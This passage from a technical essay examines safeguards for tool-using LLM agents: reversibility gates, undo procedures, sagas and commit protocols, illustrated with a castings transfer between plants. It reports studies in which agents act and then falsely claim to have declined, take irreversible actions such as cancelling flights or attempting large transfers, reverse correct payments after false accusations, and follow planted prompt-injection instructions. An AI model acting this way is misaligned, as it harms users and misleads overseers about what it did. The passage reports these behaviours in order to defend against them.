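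In the gate that Waghmare and Sufi built, rules can lower a tool's class for particular arguments. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the tool keeps its higher class. A good rule describes a harmless form of the call, because nobody can list every dangerous one. A search for dangerous words can miss a database query that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data but can also call a function that changes something. Similarly, "transfers within one building are restorable" is a safer rule than "transfers are restorable unless they cross a border".

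By default, this gate escalates every call classed R2 (recoverable at a known cost) or higher and leaves the rest to existing permissions. A company can lower the class of some calls by first saving the state they would change. The gate then lets the call through only after confirmation that the copy exists. This works for a planning table but not for a payment, because a copy of the bank balance doesn't bring the money back.

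An action's class can also depend on what the agent did before. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Without this rule, an agent that has read the company's casting prices could leak them by opening a web page whose address contains them.

### Records, searches and judges

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on similar problems before language models could use tools. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2019) reduced an agent's reward when its actions cut it off from states it could otherwise have reached. A warehouse robot that crushed a crate would lose points because no later action could restore the crate. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017) had an agent also learn how to return to its starting state, which kept it out of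 states it couldn't reliably leave. An agent needs many attempts to learn this, so it would have to train in a simulator rather than on a real milling machine.

Gates for tool calls therefore mostly rely on knowledge that exists before the agent starts. The table compares three ways of supplying it.

| Method | What the gate does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared classes | Looks up the class that people gave this kind of call | The same call always gets the same answer | The answer is wrong if the record is wrong or out of date |
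| Search for an inverse | Looks for a sequence of calls that leads back to the earlier state | A person can inspect the proposed way back | The gate doesn't test whether that way works |
| A language model's judgment | Gives the call to a second model, which judges whether anyone could undo it | It can deal with tools that nobody has described | The model may be wrong, and there is no record to check its answer against |

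One judging prompt reproduced in *POLAR* allows only two answers, "reversible" and "irreversible", and the gate blocks the call if it gets any other reply. This check does not catch a wrong answer if it is one of the two allowed words.

The methods overlap more than the table shows. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their registry of classes with the help of AI, so the declared classes also rely partly on a language model's judgment. Because the model made that judgment long before the action, people have time to correct it.

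### A score for a stock transfer

*POLAR* searches for an inverse and scores what it finds. For each tool that changes something, a person first uses five relations to describe how its effects can be reversed. In the formulas, *w* is the person's confidence in the description (greater than 0 and at most 1), and *l* is the share of value lost in recovery (at least 0 and less than 1).

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
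|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool reverses the effect exactly | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the effect but leaves a loss | *w* × (1 − *l*) |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something for good | 0 |
| External side effect | The action reaches someone or something outside the system | 0 |

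A sequence of steps is only as recoverable as its weakest step:

*score of the sequence = lowest score of any step.*

The gate blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete way back.

Suppose the stock agent proposes to post the transfer of 300 castings and book a truck for €1,500. The transfer is reversible while the castings are still at plant B, and the engineer who described it set *w* at 0.99. The castings are still there, so the transfer scores 0.99. The carrier charges €150 for a cancellation, a tenth of the price, so *l* is 0.10. With a *w* of 0.95, the booking scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The gate uses the lower score, 0.855, and allows both calls. If the carrier charged 20%, the booking would score 0.76 and the gate would block it. If the agent also wanted to e-mail a customer that the castings were on their way, the lowest score would fall to 0.

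The example also shows that the score doesn't account for the absolute cost of an action. Cancelling a €1 million steel order for a 10% fee would score 0.855 too, although it costs €100,000. The gate also uses the state at the moment of the call. The castings are always at plant B when an agent proposes to send them away, so that condition holds whether the truck leaves in five minutes or in two days.

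The score took only four values across 979 sequences that the gate approved: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. It therefore worked much like another set of classes, although its formula suggests finer grading. Changing the loss weights made little difference to the results for the one model tested this way, but this doesn't show that the descriptions were right.

### Better results for weak agents

The gate's test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Six models attempted 150 runs in each domain, with and without the gate. The table shows how much the gate changed the average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. The two models at the bottom of the table had the highest airline scores without the gate.

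| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Rewards rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, but many of the differences were small, and some runs ended in technical errors. A second analysis compared only runs that finished without an error both with and without the gate. In that analysis, four gains and four losses had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Three of those gains were for weaker models on airline tasks, and three of those losses were in retail.

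The retail losses may have occurred because the gate often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods as external side effects, although customers may legitimately ask for either. It blocked 150 returns with GPT-OSS 120B alone. An industrial agent would have the same problem, because dispatching finished goods is irreversible but is also the factory's purpose. Escalating such calls would make more sense than blocking them. *POLAR* includes a version that asks the user for consent, but the surviving records of its results contradict one another, so its effect is unknown.

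The airline gains are harder to interpret. In one variant for Qwen3 8B, the gate counted an action as reversible only if it had an exact inverse. No airline tool had one, so the gate blocked almost every change. This variant raised the average reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same tests. The search for an inverse may therefore have added nothing, and a weak agent may have done better because it couldn't change much.

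A language-model judge, adapted from an earlier method called InferAct, did about as well as the inverse search. It improved on the unguarded agent in 9 of the 18 combinations. The inverse search scored higher than the judge in all six airline combinations, but the judge scored higher in 10 of the other 12. The judge ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so a current model might judge better. These results don't show which method is best, and they give a company with strong agents little reason to install a gate that blocks everything below a fixed score.

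### Do people agree on the classes?

Declared classes avoid the search, but people have to agree on them. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in class R0, for tools that change nothing, and 115 in class R4, for tools whose effects nobody can undo. The other 88 are in the three classes in between.

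Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The table shows where they differed.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, the two smallest classes, so the overall match of 51% understates agreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its actual size raises the figure to about 74%. But the middle classes matter most for a gate, because harmless actions such as reading a stock level are easy to classify. For the tools that the registry lists as restorable, Sufi almost always chose a higher class. Some of these differences came from assumptions about who might already have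 seen a change or who could reverse it.

The review can't show which ratings are correct. Sufi, a co-author, approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI had overlooked that a search tool could also write its results to a file. A plant would learn more by having a planner, a buyer and a warehouse manager rate the same actions separately.

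Tools often come with their own labels. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems, though its specification warns against trusting labels from unknown sources. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for the 481 tools with comparable labels. The results differed from the registry for 118 tools, or 25%. In 20 cases, a gate using the labels would let through a call that a gate using the registry would escalate, and in 41 cases it would escalate a call that the registry-based gate would let through. Ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible had labels that translated to "no effect".

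Part of the difference comes from the labels themselves. No combination of them means "recoverable for a known fee", so none of the 13 compensable tools could match. Many industrial actions belong to this class, such as booking trucks and cancelling orders outside the firm zone.

### Attacks caught and approvals needed

To estimate how often such a gate would interrupt people, Waghmare and Sufi applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents in simulated offices, banks, shops and other services. In 949 runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in what the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of these successes to a particular action. The table compares their gate with two simpler rules.

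| Rule | Attack actions escalated, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs without a request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate only severe actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Escalate every change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility classes, with earlier reading taken into account | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The perfect score in the bottom row depends on treating a web visit as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 of the 29 attacks, the same number as the rule that escalates every change. The test used only those 29 attacks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence of how the gate would handle other attacks.

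In ordinary runs, the gate would have escalated 22% of all calls for approval, slightly more than if it had escalated every change. Saving a copy first removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Sorting actions into five classes therefore did not reduce interruptions in this test, but it could in a plant where agents make many restorable changes, such as adjusting reorder points between planning runs.

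The runs were recordings, so nobody answered the requests for approval. A refusal might have made the agent stop, try another approach or ask again, and a busy person might have approved an attack.

### When undoing erases later work

A gate that allows a call because an undo procedure exists depends on that procedure working. In experiments on real files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that undo procedures sometimes did more damage than the original mistake.

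In one test, an agent edited a file, a second person edited it afterwards, and then the software undid the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi tried three methods on four versions of the file:

- *Restoring the saved copy* brought back the original file but erased the second person's work every time.
- *Restoring only if nothing had changed since* left the file alone every time, so the later work survived but so did the agent's mistake.
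- *Merging the changes* removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

In a test with Git, a program that programmers use to record versions of their files, the usual undo command could remove the wrong version. The command removes the latest recorded version, so if a colleague had recorded one after the agent's, it removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place.

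Stock records have the same problem. Suppose plant B's record shows 400 castings when an agent wrongly posts 300 of them to plant A, leaving 100 on B's record. The milling line then uses 50. If software restores the saved figure, the record shows 400 castings although only 350 are on the shelf. Adding 300 to the current figure gives the correct total of 350. To undo a stock change, software should therefore reverse the agent's own change and leave later changes alone. A setting such as a reorder point has no quantity to add back or subtract, so the software can restore the old value only if nobody has changed it since. A database test confirmed that this kind of condition protects later work when changes are made one after another. In a plant, however, someone may change the record while the software is restoring it.

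Whether an action can be undone can also depend on circumstances that aren't clear from the tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab that held unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Similarly, a plant using the same tool call may be able to cancel an order free of charge with one supplier but not at all with another.

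### Undoing work that was right

Even a perfect undo is harmful if the original action was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would damage good work after a false accusation. In one of its 365 tasks, an agent has correctly paid €12,000 to a supplier's or partner's authorised account, and a message then claims that the account is dead. The records support the payment, but the agent cannot check the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the payment alone and ask for evidence. It would do damage if it reversed the transfer and sent the money to an unverified account.

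Fourteen models took the test in the same software environment. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax M2.7 in 60%. Some did so after finding the evidence that supported their earlier work.

Mao and colleagues then tried a gate on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. It held any rollback, deletion or other reversal of verified work until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the instruction a second time. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. Damage included wrongful rollbacks, deletions, redirected payments and other harmful corrections. A program measured it by running fixed events against the final state, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's assessment.

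Telling the agents to require new evidence before reversing anything reduced damage almost as much, to 13.2% of runs. An instruction is easier to implement than a gate, but it works only while the agent follows it. A third version activated the gate only when the conversation already showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence, and damage occurred in 10.8% of runs.

Every accusation in the test was false, which may make the gate look better than it would in use. A gate that blocked every correction would have prevented all of the damage. In a factory, many complaints are justified, and a gate that held back the recall of a faulty batch because there was no new evidence could do serious harm. To judge the 72% figure, a company would also need to know how often the gate delays justified corrections.

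The test still shows that a gate has to check undo actions as carefully as any other action. If the original transfer to plant A was right, sending the castings back is a new mistake with its own costs.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

A company could do without a gate if agents reliably stopped themselves. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated software. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but the other contains a reason not to act, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a failed check. To get a pair right, an agent has to carry out the first task and decline or ask for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

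The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have, but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful when the task would change something, declining correctly in 58.5% of such cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only called for information.

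In 115 of the runs where the agent should have declined (2.6%), it acted and then claimed it had not. On tasks that change something, the rate was much higher for some models, including GPT-5.1 (10.1%) and GPT-5.2 (8.6%). In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and book another. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user with neither flight. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

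A purchasing agent could give up a delivery slot before checking whether another supplier has the castings. A useful software check would block the cancellation until the replacement is certain. Better information alone might not be enough. In tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's reply.

Because agents sometimes claim to have declined a transfer that they actually made, a company can confirm a refusal only by checking the log of executed calls. A dashboard that counts refusals from the agents' own messages would record some completed transfers as prevented.

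### Why this isn't evidence of harm prevented

All of these tests ran in software, so no machine could cut the wrong part and no supplier could sell a slot. They also measured different things: task success, approval requests, attacks escalated, damage after false accusations, and correct decisions to decline. None measured how much harm a gate prevents in ordinary operation. *POLAR*'s log of 1,745 blocked decisions, for example, doesn't show which of the blocked calls would have been harmful.

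For a plant, the value of a gate that blocks calls is roughly

*benefit = harmful calls stopped × average loss − harmless calls stopped × average cost of delay.*

Suppose a gate stops 8 harmful calls a month that would each have cost €5,000, and delays 400 harmless calls at a cost of €50 each. The net benefit is €40,000 − €20,000 = €20,000 a month. If the same gate stopped 1,000 harmless calls, the company would lose €10,000 a month. A gate that catches the same harmful calls can therefore be worth having in one plant but not in another. None of the figures published in the four studies can be used in this formula for a factory.

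A company could collect the figures itself by running the gate for a few months without letting it block anything. *POLAR* has a mode for this that only logs the gate's decisions. Planners would then examine the calls the gate would have stopped and a sample of those it would have allowed. Harmful calls may be rare, so a short trial could easily miss the worst kind.

### What an industrial registry would need

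Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an agent shouldn't be allowed to act alone just because an undo command exists. Besides the three requirements for exact restoration, they want a tested way to reverse the action and protection for later work. An industrial registry would need entries for all of these and some others, mainly because the time for undoing an action runs out and recovery costs money. A record for the transfer of castings could look like this.

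| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Calls covered | Transfers of up to 500 castings between the company's own plants |
| State affected | Stock at both plants and one truck booking |
| Way back | Cancel the transfer and the truck, then put the goods back on the shelf |
| Authority | The agent may cancel both bookings; the shift manager must order the unloading |
| Undo window | Until the truck leaves, at 14:00 at the latest |
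| Remaining cost | €150 for the truck and an hour of a forklift driver's time |
| Later work to protect | Any use, sale or reordering of castings at either plant since the transfer |
| Outside effects | The carrier sees the booking; customers receive no message |
| Last test | Date, result and the person responsible |

The entry for authority shows why assigning one class to the whole tool would be too coarse. The agent can reverse the records by itself, but it can't unload the truck. If the shift manager goes home at 13:00, the undo window may close then, an hour before the truck leaves.

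Testing whether actions can be undone takes the most work. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier passed all 738 checks of whether it applied its rules as written, but the checks were derived from those same rules, so they couldn't reveal a wrong one. Waghmare and Sufi tested the real effects of only a few tools, and even among these they found an undo command that failed in one situation. A plant can practise cancelling a transfer with some extra handling work. For actions like milling a casting, which can't be undone, the company can skip looking for a way to reverse them and concentrate on checks before the cut. It would also have to update the records whenever a contract, a permission or a piece of software changes, and *POLAR* gives no figures for how much work this takes.

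Even a complete and accurate registry would not have kept plant B running in the castings case. The gate would have allowed the transfer, since the agent could still cancel it that morning. It might have escalated the change to a later delivery date to a buyer, because only the supplier could restore the old date. But the buyer, like the profit check, would have had no information about the transfer.

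## How can several agents commit together or not at all?

Anyone who saw the transfer and the later delivery side by side would have allowed only one of them. To do this automatically, software has to treat decisions by different agents as parts of one change. Database researchers have worked on this since the 1970s, because banks have the same problem when two programs change related accounts.

Some decisions consist of steps that are useful only together. For example, a transfer to plant A needs the castings, a truck and time on A's milling machine, and a wasted truck trip costs money. Other decisions conflict, as in the castings case, where either decision can go ahead but not both. Two-phase commit and sagas suit steps that belong together, while version checks and reservations block changes that conflict with earlier ones.

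Many agent systems have no such protection. *S-Bus* cites an analysis of 200 production traces in which consistency errors made up 23–31% of failures in systems built with LangGraph. The share could be quite different in a factory.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit makes several systems carry out a change together or not at all. For the transfer, these systems could be plant B's warehouse system, the carrier's booking system and plant A's machine schedule. A program called the coordinator runs the process in two rounds.

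1. *Prepare.* The coordinator asks each participant whether it can do its part. A participant that can do so saves the change to disk, locks whatever the change affects and votes yes. After that, it has to be able to complete the change even if its power fails in between.
2. *Commit.* If every participant votes yes, the coordinator records the decision and tells them all to apply the change. If one votes no or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator tells them all to drop it.

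The company therefore never ends up with a truck but no castings. However, participants sometimes have to wait. If the coordinator crashes after plant B's warehouse system has voted yes, the 300 castings stay locked until the coordinator returns. The warehouse system can't release them, because the other participants may already have applied the change, and it can't ship them, because the others may have dropped it.

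*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) cites this blocking and the extra coordination as reasons for choosing another method for its language-model agents. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* adds that a lock shared by several participants is hard to obtain, and can be impossible when the network between them fails.

Two-phase commit also wouldn't have protected plant B if each agent had used it separately. All participants in the transfer would have voted yes, and so would all participants in the delivery change. Two-phase commit would have worked if plant B's weekly plan had been a participant in both votes, with a rule to vote no on any change that left fewer than 100 castings for a week.

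### One plan, version 7

A version check avoids long locks. Each record has a number that goes up with every change. An agent notes the number when it reads the record, takes as long as it needs to decide, and submits a change that takes effect only if the number is still the same.

Suppose plant B's stock and deliveries are in a single plan, which is at version 7 when both agents read it.

| Time | What happens | Plan version |
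|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Both agents read the plan | 7 |
| 8:04 | The stock agent submits the transfer, based on version 7, and the system accepts it | 8 |
| 8:05 | The purchasing agent submits the later delivery, based on version 7, and the system refuses it | 8 |
| 8:06 | The purchasing agent reads the plan again and sees that plant B has only 100 castings for week 1 | 8 |
| 8:08 | It works out that plant B would have none in week 2 if the delivery moved, and declines the discount | 8 |

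The check prevents any agent from changing the plan based on an outdated version. But it protects the company only if the purchasing agent updates the plan before replying to the supplier. If the agent had accepted the discount at 8:03, the system's refusal two minutes later would not have undone the acceptance.

A refusal also doesn't make an agent reconsider. The purchasing agent could read version 8, ignore what had changed and submit the same delivery date again. The version number would now be right, so the check would accept the date.

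Repeated refusals also waste time and money. *CoAgent* objects to both locking and aborting because they waste long, expensive model runs. Suppose an agent needs five minutes to plan, and other agents change the plan at random times, every two minutes on average. The chance that nothing changes in those five minutes is e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 8%, so the agent would need about 12 attempts on average. Hasty agents could keep forcing a slow, careful one to start again.

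### Two records, no conflict

Splitting the plan into smaller records keeps a change to one part from holding up work on another, but it also allows the castings conflict. Suppose plant B's stock and its next delivery are now separate records, both at version 7.

| Time | What happens | Stock record | Delivery record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Both agents read both records | 7 | 7 |
| 8:04 | The stock agent changes the stock record, which is still at version 7 | 8 | 7 |
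| 8:05 | The purchasing agent changes the delivery record, which is still at version 7 | 8 | 8 |

The system accepts both changes, and plant B has no castings at the start of week 2.

One solution is to check every record an agent has read, including those it doesn't change. The purchasing agent read version 7 of the stock record, which is now at version 8, so the system would refuse the later delivery. This works only if the system tracks what the agent read. If the agent learned from a colleague's message that plant B had plenty of castings, there may be no version number to compare.

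A more direct solution is to check the joint constraint. Whenever an agent submits a change, the system calculates plant B's stock for every week, including all the changes it has already accepted. With the transfer already accepted, the later delivery would leave plant B short in week 2, so the system rejects it.

The calculation and the change have to use the same state of the plan, or another agent could take the castings in between. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, require this of any system built to their design, which must check and commit without interruption, or check again if the state has changed. They say that engineers must make sure a system meets this requirement, and that their proofs don't show that it does.

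Agents still need this check even when they all have the same records. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that systems in which agents share program code often synchronise their files but not their assumptions. Similarly, two agents can hold identical, up-to-date copies of plant B's records and still both assume that the spare castings are theirs to use.

### Reservations that lapse

A *reservation* is a temporary hold on stock, capacity or money that lapses unless the agent confirms it. Before the transfer, plant B has 400 castings to spare through week 4. At 8:01 the stock agent reserves 300 of them for half an hour while it looks for a truck. At 8:05 the purchasing agent, whose later delivery would use up all 400, finds only 100 free, so the system rejects its request. If the stock agent finds a truck by 8:31, it confirms the reservation. If it crashes first, the hold lapses at 8:31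 and the purchasing agent can try again.

While the hold lasts, nobody else can take the castings. Reservations also cause fewer needless refusals than version numbers. Two agents that want 100 castings each can both have them, whereas a version check would make one of them plan again. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) cites the escrow method, an older database technique that handles quantities this way.

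If the stock agent confirms at 8:32, after the expiry, the purchasing agent may already have used the spare castings, so the system has to refuse late confirmations. The truck must not leave until the confirmation has gone through.

It's hard to choose the right length for a hold. A short one lapses before the carrier answers, while a long one ties up stock that others need. The average amount on hold is

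*reservations per hour × castings per reservation × hours held.*

If agents make 20 reservations of 50 castings in an eight-hour day and hold each for four hours, an average of 500 castings are on hold, which is more than plant B's total stock in week 1. With one-hour holds, the average is 125. The formula also counts reservations that the agents never confirm, so an agent that reserves stock for every option it considers can cause a shortage even if it uses no castings.

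### Sagas

Locks and holds suit changes that take seconds or minutes. To keep long transactions from delaying shorter ones, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting each long transaction into a series of short steps that take effect one at a time, so other work can run in between. Each step has a compensating step, and the database guarantees that either all steps complete or compensating steps make up for the part already done.

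The transfer to plant A could have these steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve time on plant A's mill | Release it |
| 2 | Book a truck | Cancel it for €150 |
| 3 | Load the castings and take them out of plant B's stock record | Unload them and add them back |

If the forklift breaks down before step 3, the software cancels the truck and then releases the mill. In general, if step *j* + 1 fails, the software runs the compensating steps from *j* back to 1.

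Because each step takes effect at once, others can rely on it before the saga finishes. A customer service agent may promise a delivery date as soon as it sees the mill reservation, and releasing the mill later doesn't withdraw the promise. A compensating step can also fail, for example if the carrier no longer accepts cancellations. And because a saga responds only when a step fails, no compensation starts in the castings case, where every step of both agents succeeds.

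### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng adapted sagas to language-model agents. In their design, software outside the agents logs each action, its inputs, its result, the reasons for it and the action that would compensate for it, and records which actions depend on others. If a flight booking fails, the software uses this record to cancel the hotel and train bookings that depend on it. Separate agents, which see only a small part of the task, check the plan against its constraints.

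The design is meant to guarantee either a completed plan or a return to the original state. The second guarantee is too strong, since cancelling a flight in the paper's own travel example costs a fee. For a plant, it would be safer to guarantee that an uncompleted plan ends in a state the company has accepted in advance.

Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family wants Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., but one member's plane lands three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke the instructions by leaving the oven unattended, allowing 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moving dinner to 6:30. In another, after a traffic alert at 1 p.m., DeepSeek R1 planned for a driver to set off for the airport, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A factory agent that made this kind of mistake would schedule work on castings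 that plant A had already cut.

A log of completed actions that no agent can rewrite is a sensible remedy, and probably the most useful part of the design for a plant. However, there is little evidence for the whole system. The paper compares single cases and gives no success rates or formal proof. It claims that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but also calls o1's schedule feasible. The models are well out of date, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

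### Holding a whole task until one commit

A saga lets each step take effect and repairs any damage later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase procedure that instead holds back the effects of a whole task until software has checked them together.

1. *Prepare.* The agent works on a private copy of its files. Messages, bookings and other outside actions wait in an *outbox*. The software also records which results the agent used for which action.
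2. *Validate.* The software examines the whole task, including the sources of each message and the agent's authority to send it.
3. *Commit or abort.* If the task passes, the changes to the files take effect and the outbox releases its contents. Otherwise the software discards both.

This can catch a problem that isn't visible in any single call. Suppose a purchasing agent reads plant B's stock, writes a summary and e-mails it to a supplier. Each call is routine, but together they let the supplier learn how badly the company needs castings.

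Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent did something forbidden in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and research stopped 14 cases in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds with Cordon when simulated users approved every request, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. Cordon made no measurable difference to success on two sets of ordinary tasks.

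The team built the 45 tasks from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules are meant to recognise. The result shows that these rules work as intended, but a plant would have to write its own, including one for the weekly supply of castings. The paper states nine rules for a valid commit and uses them to judge the tests, but doesn't prove that the software always follows them.

In 15 trials with failed tasks, Cordon cancelled the prepared changes and restored the files in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. But this covers only files and settings under Cordon's control. Once a message or booking has left the outbox, Cordon can only record what happened and help with compensation.

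Some actions can't wait in an outbox. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about attacks on agents, distinguishes requests that only report success from requests whose answer the agent needs. The software can hold a notice to plant A while the agent carries on, but it can't hold a question about whether a carrier has a truck on Thursday, because the agent needs the answer to continue.

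Cordon treats each task as a separate unit, but the castings case involves two tasks. The stock agent's task and the purchasing agent's task would both pass unless the rules tested plant B's supply against the current plan. Another paper, *MemTX*, includes a comparison that lists Cordon as having no support for several agents.

### No irreversible action on unsettled beliefs

That paper deals with a different weakness, which is that one agent's guess can become another's fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat each entry in agents' shared memory as provisional until it has passed four checks:

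- The writer is confident enough, or the source is trusted enough.
- The entry is valid at the present time.
- It doesn't conflict with another entry about the same property of the same thing.
- It doesn't depend on an entry that someone is withdrawing.

MemTX normally blocks an agent's irreversible tool calls while any agent has an open provisional entry that is missing from the calling agent's view of the memory. If someone later withdraws an accepted entry, MemTX also withdraws or quarantines everything recorded as derived from it. It can only flag irreversible actions that relied on the entry.

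The test had 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without, plus another 56 in which several faults often occurred in a row. The table compares the share of cases each model got right with the result of the best of eight other methods.

| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best other method | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
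| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

In another 24 simulated refunds, MemTX was the only method that caused no wrong irreversible action with any of the five models. With so few refunds, the true rate of such actions for a single model could be as high as about 12%.

Li and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and designed each group of harder cases so that passing it required a particular part of their system. They also wrote their own versions of the competing systems from the published descriptions. Their system's lead over other methods is therefore likely to be smaller on problems chosen by someone else.

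### What 5.5 million states prove

Li and colleagues also checked their program formally, using a computer to go through every situation the program could reach in ten steps with up to four memory entries and three simultaneous transactions. Counting equivalent situations as one, the computer checked 5,530,160 situations and found no violation of the rule for irreversible calls or the rule for withdrawing derived entries. The checks also exposed an error, which the team corrected, in which aborting a transaction failed to withdraw some dependent entries.

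This is good evidence that the program follows its rules on a small scale. The team limited the exhaustive search to four entries and ten steps, and reduced the number of risk levels and entry types. A second round of random tests used all the risk levels and entry types, but random tests can miss rare errors. Neither check can show that an entry is true or that the rules are right.

One of the rules is weak. For the riskiest transactions, it requires the memory to contain at least one fully confirmed entry, but the entry needn't have anything to do with the action. A confirmed note about pump housings would satisfy the rule for a transfer of castings. The main tests with language models didn't use this rule. In separate runs, the rule made little difference when the memory already held confirmed entries, and blocked some legitimate work when the memory held none.

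Retrying also caused failures in the harder cases. MemTX correctly refused an outdated entry, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction. Because this transaction started from the current memory, the entry no longer counted as outdated. With three of the five models, none of the nine methods caught this. In other cases, agents copied information without recording its source, and every method failed every time. If an agent writes "plant B has plenty" without linking it to a stock count, correcting the count won't withdraw the claim.

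In the castings case, MemTX would probably delay the transfer without preventing it. The stock agent can't dispatch the truck while the purchasing agent's new delivery date is provisional, but it can once the date is final. The conflict check probably wouldn't stop the transfer, because it compares entries about the same property, and a stock level and a delivery date are different properties.

The rule would also be impractical in a busy plant. If agents write 60 entries an hour and each stays provisional for a minute, an average of one is provisional at any time. If they write at random times, no entry is provisional about 37% of the time. With 600 entries an hour, the average is ten, and the chance that none is provisional falls to about 1 in 22,000, so the plant would hardly ever dispatch anything. It would have to limit the block to entries relevant to the action.

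### Commit or retry

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the four classic database guarantees, known as ACID, to a single long task. *Atomicity* means that a change happens completely or not at all, *consistency* means that it complies with the rules, *isolation* means that simultaneous changes don't interfere with each other, and *durability* means that a committed change survives a crash.

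The agent works in short cycles, in which it explores the data, carries out a step and has the result checked. If the step passes, its result becomes part of the task. If it fails, the software removes the attempt from the working files and the agent's memory, and the agent tries again, up to twice.

One of the checks uses a second, very small language model to estimate how probable the agent's choice is with and without the evidence the agent has collected. If the evidence hardly changes the probability, the software treats the choice as unsupported and has the agent try again. In purchasing, this might catch an order quantity unrelated to the stock figures, but it wouldn't reveal that a well-supported order conflicts with another agent's.

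On 104 data analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using the model Qwen3.5. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In one of the six subject areas, the system's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the files and memory. This suggests that a plant should also keep an agent's abandoned plans out of the records that other agents read.

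The tasks involved no purchases, messages or machines, and deleting a failed analysis leaves nothing behind. There is also no formal proof, so the term "ACID-compliant" in the paper's subtitle describes an aim. Sun and colleagues list safe coordination between several agents as an open problem.

### Outside the database

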